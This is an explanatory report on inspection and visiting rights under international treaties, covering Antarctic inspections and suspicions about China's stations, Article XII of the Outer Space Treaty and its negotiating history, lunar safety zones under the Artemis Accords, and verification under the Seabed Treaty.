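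Inspectors encountered equipment with both scientific and military uses long before the current worries about China. The 1993 team listed equipment at Faraday for recording very low radio frequencies, and classed it as scientific research. Scientists use these frequencies to study the upper atmosphere, but navies also use them to send messages to submerged submarines. The inspectors were very probably right, but they must have relied on what they knew about the station as well as on what the equipment looked like.

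CSIS suggests modest improvements. The United States could start by analysing what past inspectors have recorded and the parties have declared about telescopes, telecommunications and satellite equipment. It could then propose new questions for the parties' online database and send inspectors to the most important sites to check the answers.

This would make it easier to notice a new dish or an undeclared receiver. It would help much less in establishing who uses the data. It also depends on governments filling in the database, which many already neglect to do.

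### The case against China

Most of the recent accusations concern China, which opened its fifth station, Qinling, on Inexpressible Island in February 2024. *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026), by the Soufan Center, an American security research group, summarises the main ones. In 2022 the US Defense Department judged that China's use of dual-use technology, facilities and research in Antarctica was "likely intended, at least in part" to improve its armed forces. The department also reported that China's four stations at the time, Great Wall, Zhongshan, Kunlun and Taishan, could operate as reference stations for BeiDou.

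Qinling was to have a satellite ground station, and in 2023 researchers at CSIS wrote that its position might allow China to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. They wrote that it might also allow China to collect radio data from rockets launched from the two countries' new space facilities.

These claims are mostly about what the equipment could do. The BeiDou claim is the most concrete, but it shows only that the stations can support a system with both civilian and military users. The claim about rockets is plausible, but Qinling is roughly 4,000 kilometres from New Zealand's launch site, so the curve of the Earth would hide a rocket from the station's dishes until it had flown well to the south. The Soufan Center cites no intercepted message, document or witness to show that a Chinese station has gathered intelligence, and it accepts that much of China's work in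 Antarctica has been scientific.

There are still reasons to take the suspicion seriously. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that China intends to be a "polar power". According to *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, China's research facilities play an important part in its space rivalry with the United States. CSIS also thinks China raised doubts about its motives by failing to report regularly while it was building Qinling.

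Inspections have not settled the matter. American inspectors found no violations at the Qinling site in 2020, but it was still a construction camp then, four years before the station opened, so their finding is little evidence about the finished ground station.

When Qinling opened, China's foreign ministry said that the station would add to scientific understanding of Antarctica, give China and other countries a place to cooperate, and help advance peace. This general statement was not a reply to the accusations and did not mention satellite data. Publishing a list of the satellites that China's dishes contact might not satisfy its critics either, because a suspicious government would doubt that the list was complete.

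### Back to security in January 2026

The United States put military questions first again in its inspection of January 2026. Between 16 and 20 January, a team visited five stations in East Antarctica: Australia's Davis and Law, China's Zhongshan, India's Bharati and Russia's Progress. The team included officials from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The State Department's announcement, quoted by Muntean, mentions "prohibited military activities and mining" before the safe operation of stations and scientific research.

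The reference to mining shows how far environmental and security concerns now overlap. The Environmental Protocol bans mining, but Washington's interest in the ban is partly strategic. After 2048 any Consultative Party can call for a conference to review the Protocol, and OSW thinks China may then turn its attention to minerals. For now, OSW considers fish, krill and other marine life China's main economic interest in the region.

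The choice of stations also fits a concern with security. Zhongshan is one of the four stations the Pentagon had linked to BeiDou, and Progress is close by. In 2025 CSIS described growing cooperation between China and Russia in this area, where Russia runs an airfield and the two countries had drilled deep into the ice together. It called for more unannounced inspections. On the opposite side of the continent, China planned to complete a new station in 2027, 11 miles from Russia's closed Russkaya station, which Russia planned to reopen and equip with a runway for long-haul aircraft.

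CSIS stressed that none of this cooperation was illegal, but warned that even legal activities could challenge American interests. Inspectors can therefore gather useful intelligence without finding a violation. For example, the length of a runway and who uses it may matter a good deal to military planners in Washington, although the treaty gives the United States no grounds for complaint.

Muntean argues that inspections like this one deter misconduct and give governments oversight. Deterrence is plausible for weapons or a military building, which a host would not want observers to find, but less convincing for a ground station whose operators can change what it does after the observers leave. The team also had only five days for five stations, which is little time to examine complicated electronics.

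The parties welcomed the American report at Hiroshima in May. Neither the communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nor Muntean's article mentions a violation. China and Russia both have a vote at these meetings, and would probably not have welcomed a report that accused either of them of running a military base. They would have had much less reason to object to one that listed their antennas without identifying their purpose.

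## Why do visits on the Moon require advance notice?

The United States wanted a right to enter stations on the Moon at any time, as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union would not accept this, so in September 1966 the Americans offered a right to visit after "reasonable advance notice". No government has had to decide how much notice that means or what happens if the host objects, because nobody has built a station on the Moon.

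### From "at all times" to advance notice

On 16 June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each sent the United Nations a draft treaty. The American text, published as the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Its Article 6 opened all areas of these bodies, including every station and space vehicle, to other states working there. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces this article to the Antarctic Treaty. It also describes the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space and gave free access to all regions of celestial bodies, but did not mention entering stations.

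A legal subcommittee of 28 countries began work on the drafts in Geneva on 12 July. The main proposals on access, most of which are in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), differed over who could visit and when:

| Proposal | Who may enter a station | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 16 June | States conducting activities on celestial bodies | At all times |
| Soviet Union, 29 July | Parties conducting such activities, on a basis of reciprocity | At a time both sides agree |
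| Italy, 3 August | Any party | Immediately, unless the timing would endanger the crew or the station's operation |
| Japan, 4 August | Parties conducting such activities | At all times, but visitors must take care not to interfere |
| Final text | Any party, on a basis of reciprocity | After reasonable advance notice |

Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, described his changes as drafting points. His delegation argued that an absolute right of access could endanger astronauts or disrupt a station's work. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that the changes would frustrate the right of access. He added that inspections in Antarctica, which had begun three years earlier, had caused no difficulties.

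The safety argument persuaded some countries that usually sided with Washington, and Italy and Japan proposed ways to address it without requiring the host's agreement. On 3 August Goldberg said he could readily adopt the Japanese idea if the Soviet objection was really about safety, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966). But he said requiring prior agreement implied "a sort of veto". Morozov still insisted on agreed dates, and complained that the Americans had not suggested a practical way to apply free access to space vehicles. His insistence suggests that Moscow wanted some control over visits as well as protection for its crews.

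The Americans presented their compromise when the subcommittee met again in New York in September. It dropped "at all times" and accepted reciprocity, but replaced the agreed date with advance notice and consultation. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Goldberg credits Japan and Italy with some of the ideas. Italy withdrew its proposal in favour of the American one.

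The Soviet delegation would not formally approve any more articles until the subcommittee resolved a separate dispute about tracking stations. Twenty-three countries had agreements that helped the United States track its spacecraft, and the Soviet Union wanted equal treatment from them. It eventually settled for a duty to consider tracking requests on an equal basis. On 8 December the negotiators announced agreement on the whole treaty, including the American wording on visits.

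### What may visitors enter, and who may go?

The treaty does not define the "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" that Article XII opens to visitors, but the list is so broad that this may not matter much. A crewed base is a station, a lander is a space vehicle, and a rover or a drill is at least equipment. The article covers only objects on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so the owner of a capsule orbiting the Moon need not admit anyone.

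The negotiators argued about the word "installations" in a different article, the one that bans military bases. Dembling (1997), in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, recalls that the Soviets wanted to include it because the Russian words for "bases" and "fortifications" suggested purely military facilities. An installation might serve peaceful purposes even if soldiers had built it or lived in it. The United States accepted the word, and in return the Soviets accepted that military equipment could be used for peaceful exploration. A visitor who found such equipment would therefore have to judge its purpose. Goldberg thought a rocket with a nuclear warhead would be easy to judge, because nobody could claim it was for research.

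The treaty does not define "representatives" either. Antarctic observers must be nationals of the state that names them, but Article XII has no such rule, so a government without a spacecraft could presumably ask another country's astronaut to represent it. A robot is less likely to qualify because the word normally means people, though sending one might be the safest way to visit an unoccupied lander.

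Representatives also lack the clear legal protection that the Antarctic Treaty gives observers. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its registry and their personnel. A visiting astronaut would probably remain under the jurisdiction of the state that sent their spacecraft, but the host would have jurisdiction over the station. The treaty has no rule on whose courts would try a visitor accused of breaking something inside the station.

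### What does reciprocity require?

According to Dembling and Arons, the Soviet delegation insisted on reciprocity but never adequately explained what it meant. Other delegations worried that a state that did not want to visit anyone might claim it need not admit anyone either. They also worried that a state with no station might have no right to visit one, and that a state with one station might get to see only one of another state's five.

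Goldberg interpreted reciprocity more narrowly. A state could visit whether or not the host had ever asked to visit it, but a state that had refused another state's visit could not complain if that state refused it too. He agreed to include the word "reciprocity" if everyone shared this interpretation. Under this interpretation, a country with nothing on the Moon keeps its right to visit, because it has never turned anyone away.

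The final wording gives this interpretation some support. The American and Soviet proposals both limited visits to states active on celestial bodies, but Article XII omits that limit. It would be odd for the article to open stations to every party and then exclude most of them through the word "reciprocity".

Goldberg had said that the treaty did not need to mention reciprocity, because existing law already let a state refuse visitors from a government that had refused its own. If he was right, the phrase adds nothing on his interpretation, but lawyers usually assume that the words of a treaty have some effect. A host could therefore reasonably argue that the phrase limits visits to states that have something to show in return. The American interpretation still seems better, partly because the Soviets did not offer a clear alternative when they had the chance.

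### How much notice, and can the host refuse?

Article XII does not set a number of days. Because the notice is meant to allow for consultation and safety measures, its length should depend on the place. A visit to a dead lander might require almost no notice, while a crewed station might need time to arrange spare oxygen and keep its vehicles out of the way.

A crew coming from Earth could hardly surprise anyone, since other countries would notice the launch and the journey takes about three days. Advance notice matters more between neighbouring bases, where visitors might arrive within an hour of setting out.

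Visitors also have to know that a station exists. The United States wanted to require states to report the location and nature of their activities on celestial bodies, while the Soviet Union wanted reporting to be voluntary. Under Article XI, states agree to report "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a government could omit activities it wants to hide.

The main dispute is whether a host can use the consultation to keep visitors out. Goldberg told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1967 that the notice requirement gave the host no veto. He had already said this at the United Nations in December 1966, so other governments had heard the American view before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty.

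Goldberg defended the notice requirement to the senators on the safety grounds the Soviets had raised. He argued that surface travel on the Moon would be difficult and oxygen precious, and that Americans would not want a Soviet visit to put their astronauts at risk. He also thought that for some time it would be "immensely difficult" to do anything forbidden on the Moon undetected.

Those who think a host can refuse a visit may point out that Goldberg said in Geneva that dropping "at all times" would frustrate the right of access, and that his delegation then dropped the phrase. They may also argue that consultation would be of little use if the host had to accept whatever time the visitors proposed. On this view, a host that considers a visit dangerous may keep the visitors out until it agrees that the danger has passed.

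But the negotiators also left out the Soviet words that made visits "subject to agreement" on timing, which they could have used if they had wanted to require the host's consent. The treaty's article on consultation is similar. SSI's *SPS International Agreements* concludes that when a state asks for consultation about another's potentially harmful activity, the consultation must be in good faith but gives the objecting state no veto.

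The Outer Space Treaty probably allows a host to delay a visit for a real safety reason but not to refuse it altogether. Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers, describe general agreement in 1966 that a host could turn away a visitor who came at a bad time. They distinguish this from refusing entry under any circumstances.

A host could keep finding new reasons to delay a visit, and the final treaty has no general procedure for settling disputes. The American draft would have let any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, while the Soviet draft provided only for consultation. Neither side pressed its proposal. A state whose visits are repeatedly delayed could close its own stations to the host in return, but only if it has stations.

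### Why the right to visit does not extend to orbit

The access clause came from the American draft, which covered only celestial bodies. The Soviet delegation then persuaded the Americans to extend the treaty to all of outer space and to ban weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but the negotiators did not extend the right to visit. India suggested extending it because it assumed that states would one day build platforms in space. The other delegations do not seem to have taken the idea seriously.

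The United States had already accepted a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit that it would check by national technical means instead of visits. In October 1963 it supported a General Assembly resolution that called on states not to put such weapons in space. The resolution included no means of verification, but Washington supported it because it judged that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the State Department's *Outer Space Treaty*.

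However, detecting a satellite is much easier than finding out what is inside it. The best place to look for a warhead would have been the launch pad, and in 1960 Eisenhower had proposed that the United Nations verify every launch. That would have brought inspectors to sites that also served missile programmes. Opening those sites was far more sensitive than opening stations on the Moon, because no Moon stations existed yet.

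Visits in orbit would have been difficult too. American astronauts had first brought two spacecraft close together only in December 1965, and a visitor would have had to match the orbit of every satellite it wanted to examine. Both superpowers also had reconnaissance satellites. JAXA's *Weapon of Mass Destruction* reproduces Goldberg's assurance to the Senate that the treaty does not cover observation satellites. A right to inspect orbiting objects for warheads would have let each government examine the other's satellites at close range, which probably made it unattractive to both.

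### What did the Moon Agreement change?

In May 1971 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to prepare a separate treaty on the Moon, as the American lawyer Dula notes. This led to the 1979 Moon Agreement, which also applies to the other celestial bodies in the solar system. Article 15 keeps the rule on reasonable notice but drops the condition of reciprocity, which removes the doubt about whether states without a station may visit those of others.

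Unlike Article XII, Article 15 also states the purpose of a visit. Each party may "assure itself" that the others are complying with the agreement, so a visitor would not have to present an inspection as a courtesy visit. A state may act alone, with another party's help or through the United Nations, much as under the Seabed Treaty.

A government that suspects a breach may ask for consultations, which the other side must begin without delay. Any other party may join, and if the consultations fail, a party may ask the UN Secretary-General for help without the other side's consent. The agreement also counts orbits around the Moon as part of the Moon, so a party could argue that the right to visit covers spacecraft in lunar orbit. The agreement does not extend that right to orbits around the Earth.

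These improvements apply to very few of the countries likely to build on the Moon. Only 17 states remained parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. They include Australia and the Netherlands but not the United States, Russia or China. France and India have signed the agreement but not ratified it. Visits to American, Russian or Chinese stations would therefore depend on Article XII.

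### A right that nobody has used

No state is known to have visited another's facility under Article XII. The obvious reason is that there has been nothing to enter. Only twelve people, all American astronauts, have walked on the Moon. They landed between 1969 and 1972, and none stayed much longer than three days, so a foreign crew that wanted to visit them would have had to leave Earth before they landed.

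Several countries have since landed uncrewed spacecraft and rovers on the Moon, but sending people to inspect one would cost far more than the information is worth. Cameras in lunar orbit can already photograph many of these sites, and their operators do not have to give notice. The closest thing to a visit came in November 1969, when the Apollo 12 crew walked to the Surveyor 3 probe and removed its camera to bring back to Earth. Both spacecraft were American, so the crew did not need another country's permission.

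Lawyers therefore have to look elsewhere for guidance. Smith's commentary on Article XII, *Artículo XII*, includes a section on analogous state practice. Antarctica is the usual comparison. Dembling and Arons call the Antarctic Treaty an obvious precedent for a space treaty, and Goldberg used its inspections as evidence that open access would work on the Moon. Those inspections are good evidence that rival governments can admit each other's officials without quarrelling, but they are less relevant to advance notice, because unexpected visitors to an Antarctic station do not deplete its air supply, as they could on the Moon.

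The meeting of an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft in orbit in July 1975 better illustrates the physical difficulty of a visit. The two cabins used different air at different pressures, so engineers had to build a module to join the spacecraft before the crews could visit each other. The governments had signed the agreement for the flight three years earlier.

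## How would a visit work beside a lunar safety zone?

The first stations on the Moon may have safety zones around them, where the operator asks others to give notice and coordinate before they start work. The idea comes from the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020. A safety zone does not cancel the right to visit a station under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty. But it could give a reluctant host more reasons to postpone a visit, and could make the station harder for a rival to observe from outside.

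### What the Accords say

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) describes the Accords as a political commitment, so they do not bind states as a treaty does. They cover the work of civil space agencies and those acting for them. Section 11 defines a safety zone as the area where normal operations or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". A state should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it sets up, changes or ends a zone.

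The Accords set no maximum size for a safety zone. A zone should suit the operation and its surroundings, be based on accepted science and engineering, and end when the operation ends. Any signatory may ask how the area was chosen, although national rules may limit the answer.

Section 11 of the Accords commits signatories to give notice and coordinate before they operate inside another's reasonable zone, but it does not require them to get permission. It also commits them to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies and the other provisions of the Outer Space Treaty. Those provisions include the right to visit in Article XII, though the Accords never mention that article.

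The legal basis for the zones is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty (in United Nations, 2002). The article requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. If a state has reason to believe that its planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference, it must consult before going ahead.

Article IX also gives safety zones some effect on states outside the Accords. China has not signed them, but once it knows that a landing at a certain spot could damage an American station, it has reason to believe that landing there would interfere. The treaty would then require it to consult.

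### How far landing exhaust throws debris

Supporters see safety zones as a way to prevent damage, which a nearby landing can cause. Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from the Surveyor 3 probe in 1969, and engineers later found that its exhaust had sandblasted the parts of the probe that the crew brought home. Under NASA's 2011 guidelines for protecting the Apollo sites, other landers should touch down at least two kilometres away.

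Some dust goes much farther, because the Moon has no air to slow it. Film of the Apollo landings shows dust leaving in a thin sheet, mostly one to three degrees above the ground. A grain that leaves at three degrees and one kilometre per second, which is within published estimates for fine dust, would land roughly 100 kilometres away. A zone of a few kilometres can keep landers' heavier debris away from a station but can't keep out all the fine dust. A hard landing pad would probably help more with the fine dust.

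The right size for a zone depends on how much damage counts as harmful, and the signatories have not agreed on this. Jones, in *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'*, quotes Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, an Emirati minister involved in their discussions, as saying zones "could be small, could be big". The law of the sea largely avoids the problem for oil platforms by generally limiting their safety zones to 500 metres.

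### A small area with many visitors

Space agencies want to land near the south pole because it may have water ice, which could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. The table uses dates and latitudes from Mehta's *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (2026) and KPBS's *NASA lays out moon base plans with landers, buggies and drones* (2026). Kovac's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon* (2026) reports the Chinese postponement.

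| Mission | Operator | Target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Intuitive Machines, for a NASA programme | About 85°S | Tipped over on landing in 2025 |
| Chang'e 7 | China | Near Shackleton crater, about 89°S | Postponed from 2026 to 2027 |
| MoonFall drones | NASA | South pole region | Planned for 2028 |
| Artemis IV, with crew | NASA | Candidate sites at 85–89°S | As soon as 2028 |
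| Chang'e 8 | China | 85–89°S | Planned by 2029 |
| LUPEX rover | India and Japan | Around 89°S | Planned |

No government appears to have declared a safety zone yet, but Mehta reports that NASA intends the perimeter of its planned moon base to act as one under the Accords. Carlos Garcia-Galan, NASA's moon base executive, envisions a base covering hundreds of square miles, with MoonFall drones at the corners, and expects permanent habitats in the 2030s.

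A base of 200 square miles would take up a large share of the best land. A degree of latitude on the Moon is about 30 kilometres, so the area south of 89°S is roughly 1,100 square miles. The base would cover nearly a fifth of that area if all of it lay there. A circle with a radius of two kilometres, the distance in NASA's Apollo guidelines, covers about five square miles. Protecting one landing site from heavy debris therefore could not justify the whole perimeter, although a base with several landing sites, a reactor and mines would need more room.

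Garcia-Galan also looked forward to telling others that "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up", according to KPBS. The Accords describe zones as temporary, but a zone that lasts as long as a permanent base has no foreseeable end. *Artemis moon base will cover 'hundreds of square miles' with hopping drones* reports that when a reporter asked whether the drones could help mark a keep-out zone, NASA head Jared Isaacman began by saying it was important for the United States to get there first.

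China and Russia are planning their own base, the International Lunar Research Station. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Accords on 19 October 2026. Thailand is one of the very few countries that belong to both the Accords and the Chinese-Russian project. NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, told reporters that the agency had not approached China or Russia about joining, citing the constraints on its dealings with them.

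### Protection or control?

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating any part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Jones writes that China and Russia might argue that safety zones could become disguised territorial claims. NASA's plans give this argument some support, because an operator that stays permanently and sets the size of its own zone could control the area in practice without claiming it.

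Article XII fits well with the supporters' view, because visitors can learn from a zone where they need to take precautions. A state that wants to enter a station must give notice anyway, so coordinating over the zone should require little extra.

A safety zone would change more outside the station than inside it. Without a zone, a state can rely on free access under Article I to photograph a rival's base from a rover without arranging a visit. A signatory that respects the zone has to give notice before its rover operates there, which gives the host time to move or cover equipment. Satellites can still photograph the base, but a large zone would mostly end unannounced observation from the ground, at least among signatories.

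Article XII gives the critics only part of what they want. It limits how exclusive a host's control could become, because a host that used its zone to keep out all foreign visitors would break the treaty. But the right to visit a station does not include a right to mine next to it. If an American zone covered a good ice deposit, Chinese astronauts might be able to tour the base but have nowhere nearby to drill without interfering with the base. China would have to rely on the principles of free access and due regard to argue for a share of the area.

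### A Chinese request to visit an American station

Suppose that in the 2030s NASA runs a nuclear-powered station near the Moon's south pole and has declared a safety zone around it with a radius of five kilometres. A Chinese crew lives 40 kilometres away, and China wants to send two of them to visit the station. Both countries are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, but only the United States has signed the Artemis Accords.

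China sends the American government a request with the visitors' names, a date and a route. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires reasonable advance notice, but the treaty doesn't require a separate application to cross the zone. If China wants to know why the zone reaches five kilometres, it would have to ask during the consultation, because the Accords entitle only signatories to an explanation.

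The consultation would cover practical matters, such as where the visitors would park, whether their suits work with the American airlock, and who would rescue them if their rover broke down. Engineers from the two space agencies could settle these best, but an American law, the Wolf Amendment, prevents NASA from meaningfully collaborating with China on missions, so diplomats might have to do more of the work. The law would not excuse the United States from its duties under Article XII, because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

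The United States could then set safety conditions. Article XII calls for "maximum precautions" to keep people safe and avoid interfering with the station's normal operations. The United States could reasonably ask the Chinese crew to come by rover or land at least two kilometres away, to keep a safe distance from the reactor, and to accept an escort. Closing a laboratory to protect secrets would be harder to justify, since the treaty makes no exception for confidential work. A condition that China could not meet, such as using an airlock adapter that NASA refuses to supply, would amount to a refusal.

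Next, suppose NASA replies that a cargo lander is due that day and asks the visitors to come two weeks later. NASA can probably insist on this, because the danger is real and temporary. But the zone could make repeated delays easier to defend. Under the Accords, a zone can allow for accidents as well as normal operations, and a station with a reactor and fuel tanks always carries some risk of an accident. NASA could therefore cite the zone whenever China proposed a date.

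One good way for China to test these explanations would be to check whether the station received Japanese astronauts during a week when NASA had called a visit too dangerous for Chinese ones. If it did, NASA would have to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, since the Japanese crew could have trained on its equipment, but then it could solve the problem by training the Chinese visitors too.

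Finally, if the United States refused ever to admit the visitors and gave the safety zone as its reason, it would probably breach Article XII. The Accords can't take away a right that the treaty gives China, and they commit the United States to respect the treaty. Protected areas in Antarctica don't keep inspectors out either. Under the reciprocity rule, the refusal would be easier to defend if China had already turned away American visitors.

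China still could not force its way in, since the United States keeps jurisdiction over the station under Article VIII. China could ask for consultation under Article IX if the refusal or the zone interfered with its own exploration. According to SSI, if a state refuses to consult, the dispute procedures in the UN Charter become available. These include negotiation and an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any enforcement. The International Court of Justice could hear the case only if both governments agreed.

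China's most practical response would be to close its own station to Americans, and perhaps to publish images taken from orbit. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon argued at Harvard in October 2026 that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026). For visits, lack of enforcement is a larger weakness than vagueness, because the treaty's wording gives China a fairly strong case but no one has the power to compel a visit.

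### If a company owns the station

A company's station is also open to visitors, but the duty to admit them falls on the state that must authorise the company's activities (the "appropriate" state in Article VI). If China wanted to visit an American company's station, it would therefore send its request to the US government, which would be responsible for a refusal even if the company had made the decision.

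A government can prepare for this by making access a condition of the company's licence. The company could be required to admit foreign representatives after notice, help plan their visit and report hazards. Without such a condition, the government might owe China a visit but have no power under its own law to make the company allow it. The company would have reason to object, because its rivals could learn about its drills or the quality of its ice. The two governments could agree to keep what the visitors saw confidential, but the treaty does not require this.

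It may also be unclear which state is the appropriate one. A firm from one country could operate a rover that arrived on a second country's lander, for a customer in a third. The treaty does not say that the state that registered a space object must also license its operator. Governments would be wise to settle this before launch, since a would-be visitor could otherwise spend months finding out whom to ask.

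The Accords cover only some private operators. Firefly Aerospace has a $75 million contract to carry the MoonFall drones to lunar orbit for NASA, so the United States has to take steps to ensure that the company follows the Accords on that mission. A company mining for its own profit would not be acting on NASA's behalf, so other states would have made no commitment under the Accords to respect any safety zone it announced. The treaty's rules on due regard and visits would still apply through the state that licensed the company.

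### Can the United Nations fill the gaps?

Governments are discussing some of these problems in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. In the United Nations' *Proposal for the establishment of a working group* (2019), Belgium and Greece called for a working group on space resources to consider how large an area a claim to resources could cover, how long it could last and how to settle competing claims. The committee now has such a group, and in 2024 China gave it a paper on its own legal position. That year the committee also created a team to study how states should consult one another about lunar activities.

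The Accords signatories are holding their own talks. At a meeting in Sydney in September 2025, they discussed sharing launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of their missions, according to NASA. They met again in Lima in May 2026. These talks could produce a common method for measuring safety zones, but China and Russia would have little reason to accept one they did not help write.

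The UN committee includes both camps, which makes it a better place to agree on notices. Cerezo (2026), in *SpaceLaw*, proposes that states use the committee to notify one another about nuclear reactors on the Moon. The United States is planning such reactors, and so are China and Russia together. The same notice could give the radiation limits around a reactor and name an official who handles visits. A foreign crew would then know, before asking to visit, how close it could safely go, and the host would find it harder to invent a new danger afterwards.

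## What can a state do if it suspects a weapon on the seabed?

Under the Seabed Treaty, a suspected state can usually stop an investigation by refusing to let anyone open the object. The state that suspects it can still go to the UN Security Council, but most states that could put a nuclear weapon on the seabed have a veto there.

### A cylinder in the Norwegian Sea

A Norwegian survey ship might find a steel cylinder twelve metres long on the floor of the Norwegian Sea, 150 miles from the coast, with a cable running from one end. The cylinder could be a launch tube with a nuclear missile inside. It could also be a scientific instrument or a device for listening to submarines, both of which the treaty allows.

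Article III, as reprinted by NTI, allows Norway to start observing the cylinder without telling anyone or giving a reason. It could lower a camera, record any sounds or send a small submersible round the object. James Leonard, the American delegate, told the negotiators in October 1969 that a party could go close to an installation, but not enter it or open equipment. Norway must also not interfere with the owner's activities, so it could not cut the cable or lift the cylinder to weigh it.

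Observing a suspicious cylinder from outside may not reveal whether it contains a warhead. A camera cannot show what is behind steel, and seawater absorbs radiation so strongly that a detector would have to be almost touching the cylinder to have any chance of sensing a warhead.

If a Russian naval ship arrives to service the cable, Norway knows whom to ask, and the two governments must consult to try to remove the doubt. The treaty sets no deadline. Russia could offer photographs of the inside of the cylinder, or reply only that it measures earthquakes. Other parties in the region may join the talks, as may any party that asks.

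If Norway still has doubts, it must notify all the other parties. Russia and Norway then have to cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which may include an inspection. Russia can stop the process here and keep the cylinder closed by rejecting every method Norway proposes, although a flat refusal would be hard to reconcile with the duty to cooperate. The treaty requires Norway to send the other parties a report only after an agreed check has taken place.

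Norway's last resort is the Security Council. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said in April 1970 that a party could go there without consulting first. But four of the five nuclear-armed states that have joined the treaty, all except India, can veto the Council's decisions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, so Russia could block any order to open the cylinder.

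If Norway cannot tell whose cylinder it is, it must first ask the parties in the region and any other parties. If one of them is responsible, Norway has to consult it as before. Norway may inspect the cylinder itself only if these inquiries fail, and any parties that accept its invitation may take part.

The owner therefore has an incentive to come forward. If it keeps quiet, Norway may open the cylinder, but if it claims the cylinder as a seismometer, it can refuse an inspection. However, every other party may then learn who owns the cylinder and watch it.

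Denmark handled an unidentified object in much this way in March 2023. A small cylinder that nobody had claimed was standing beside the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline in the Baltic. The Danish authorities invited the pipeline's Russian-owned operator to attend the recovery, lifted the object from a depth of 73 metres and found that it was an empty smoke buoy. No state is known to have invoked the Seabed Treaty.

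### Why Washington rejected the Moon formula

The Soviet Union originally proposed much stronger access rights. Its draft of 18 March 1969 would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles and opened every installation there to other parties on a reciprocal basis. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* confirms that the Soviets modeled their proposal on the Outer Space Treaty. The United States refused the offer of access, although in 1966 it had demanded access to stations on the Moon at all times and the Soviets had resisted.

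The American draft of 22 May banned only weapons of mass destruction, starting three miles from the coast. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) explains why it did not copy the Moon formula. States already claimed jurisdiction over parts of the seabed, and scientists and companies were using more and more of it, so a right of entry would raise difficult legal and political questions. Entry would also be dangerous at great depth and pressure. Inspectors might need special equipment built for a single installation, which would be slow and expensive to prepare.

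The United States also argued that it did not need to enter structures on the seabed. According to FAS, American officials thought a structure for nuclear weapons would be large and hard to build in secret. They also thought a government would not break the treaty for just one or two weapons, so there would be several structures to find. Checking for every kind of weapon, as the Soviet draft required, would have been much harder.

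These are reasonable arguments, but the United States also wanted to protect its own equipment on the seabed. The Soviet draft would have outlawed the fixed American systems for detecting submarines, which the United States considered essential to its defence. The May telegram assured US diplomats that their government's draft would not affect "surveillance or deployment of missile submarines".

On 19 August the Soviet Union agreed to limit the ban to weapons of mass destruction if the United States accepted a twelve-mile zone, and its new text included a "right to verify". According to *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), the United States would accept those words only if the negotiating record showed that they meant a right to observe without interfering, and that no state had to admit visitors to a seabed installation or disclose lawful activities there. Leonard gave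 the committee this interpretation almost word for word on 7 October. It would have kept Soviet inspectors away from American listening equipment, although that purpose does not appear in the telegrams.

The United States also wanted it on record that a submarine resting on the seabed would be treated like any other ship. Such a submarine may lawfully carry nuclear missiles, so a suspected state could answer that the object is a vessel and not an installation. Lord Chalfont, the British delegate, asked whether the ban covered "creepy-crawlies", vehicles that can move only along the seabed. American diplomats had instructions to confirm, if anyone asked, that the exemption for submarines did not cover these vehicles.

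### What Canada and others changed

The United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft on 7 October 1969 to the committee negotiating the treaty in Geneva, whose report includes the text (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1969). Article III gave parties a right to verify activities that raised doubts and required them to consult, but it did not specify what verification involved or what would happen if consultation failed.

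Canada submitted a working paper, CCD/270, the next day. Its delegate, George Ignatieff, complained that some possible interpretations of the "right to verify" were "not very reassuring". He wanted a sequence of steps, with access to the suspicious installation as a last resort, because he thought nobody would otherwise believe in the right. The final treaty adopted the sequence but not the access:

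| | Joint draft, 7 October 1969 | Canadian paper, 8 October 1969 | Final treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a state may observe | When activities raise doubts | At any time, without interfering | At any time, without interfering |
| If consultation fails | No further step | Request for inspection, with the owner normally granting the access required | Notice to all parties, then further checks if agreed |
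| If the owner is unknown | No rule | No rule | Inquiries, then inspection |
| Security Council | Not mentioned | May ask the owner to cooperate | May act under the UN Charter |
| Outside help | From another party | From another party or through the UN Secretary-General | From another party or through UN procedures |
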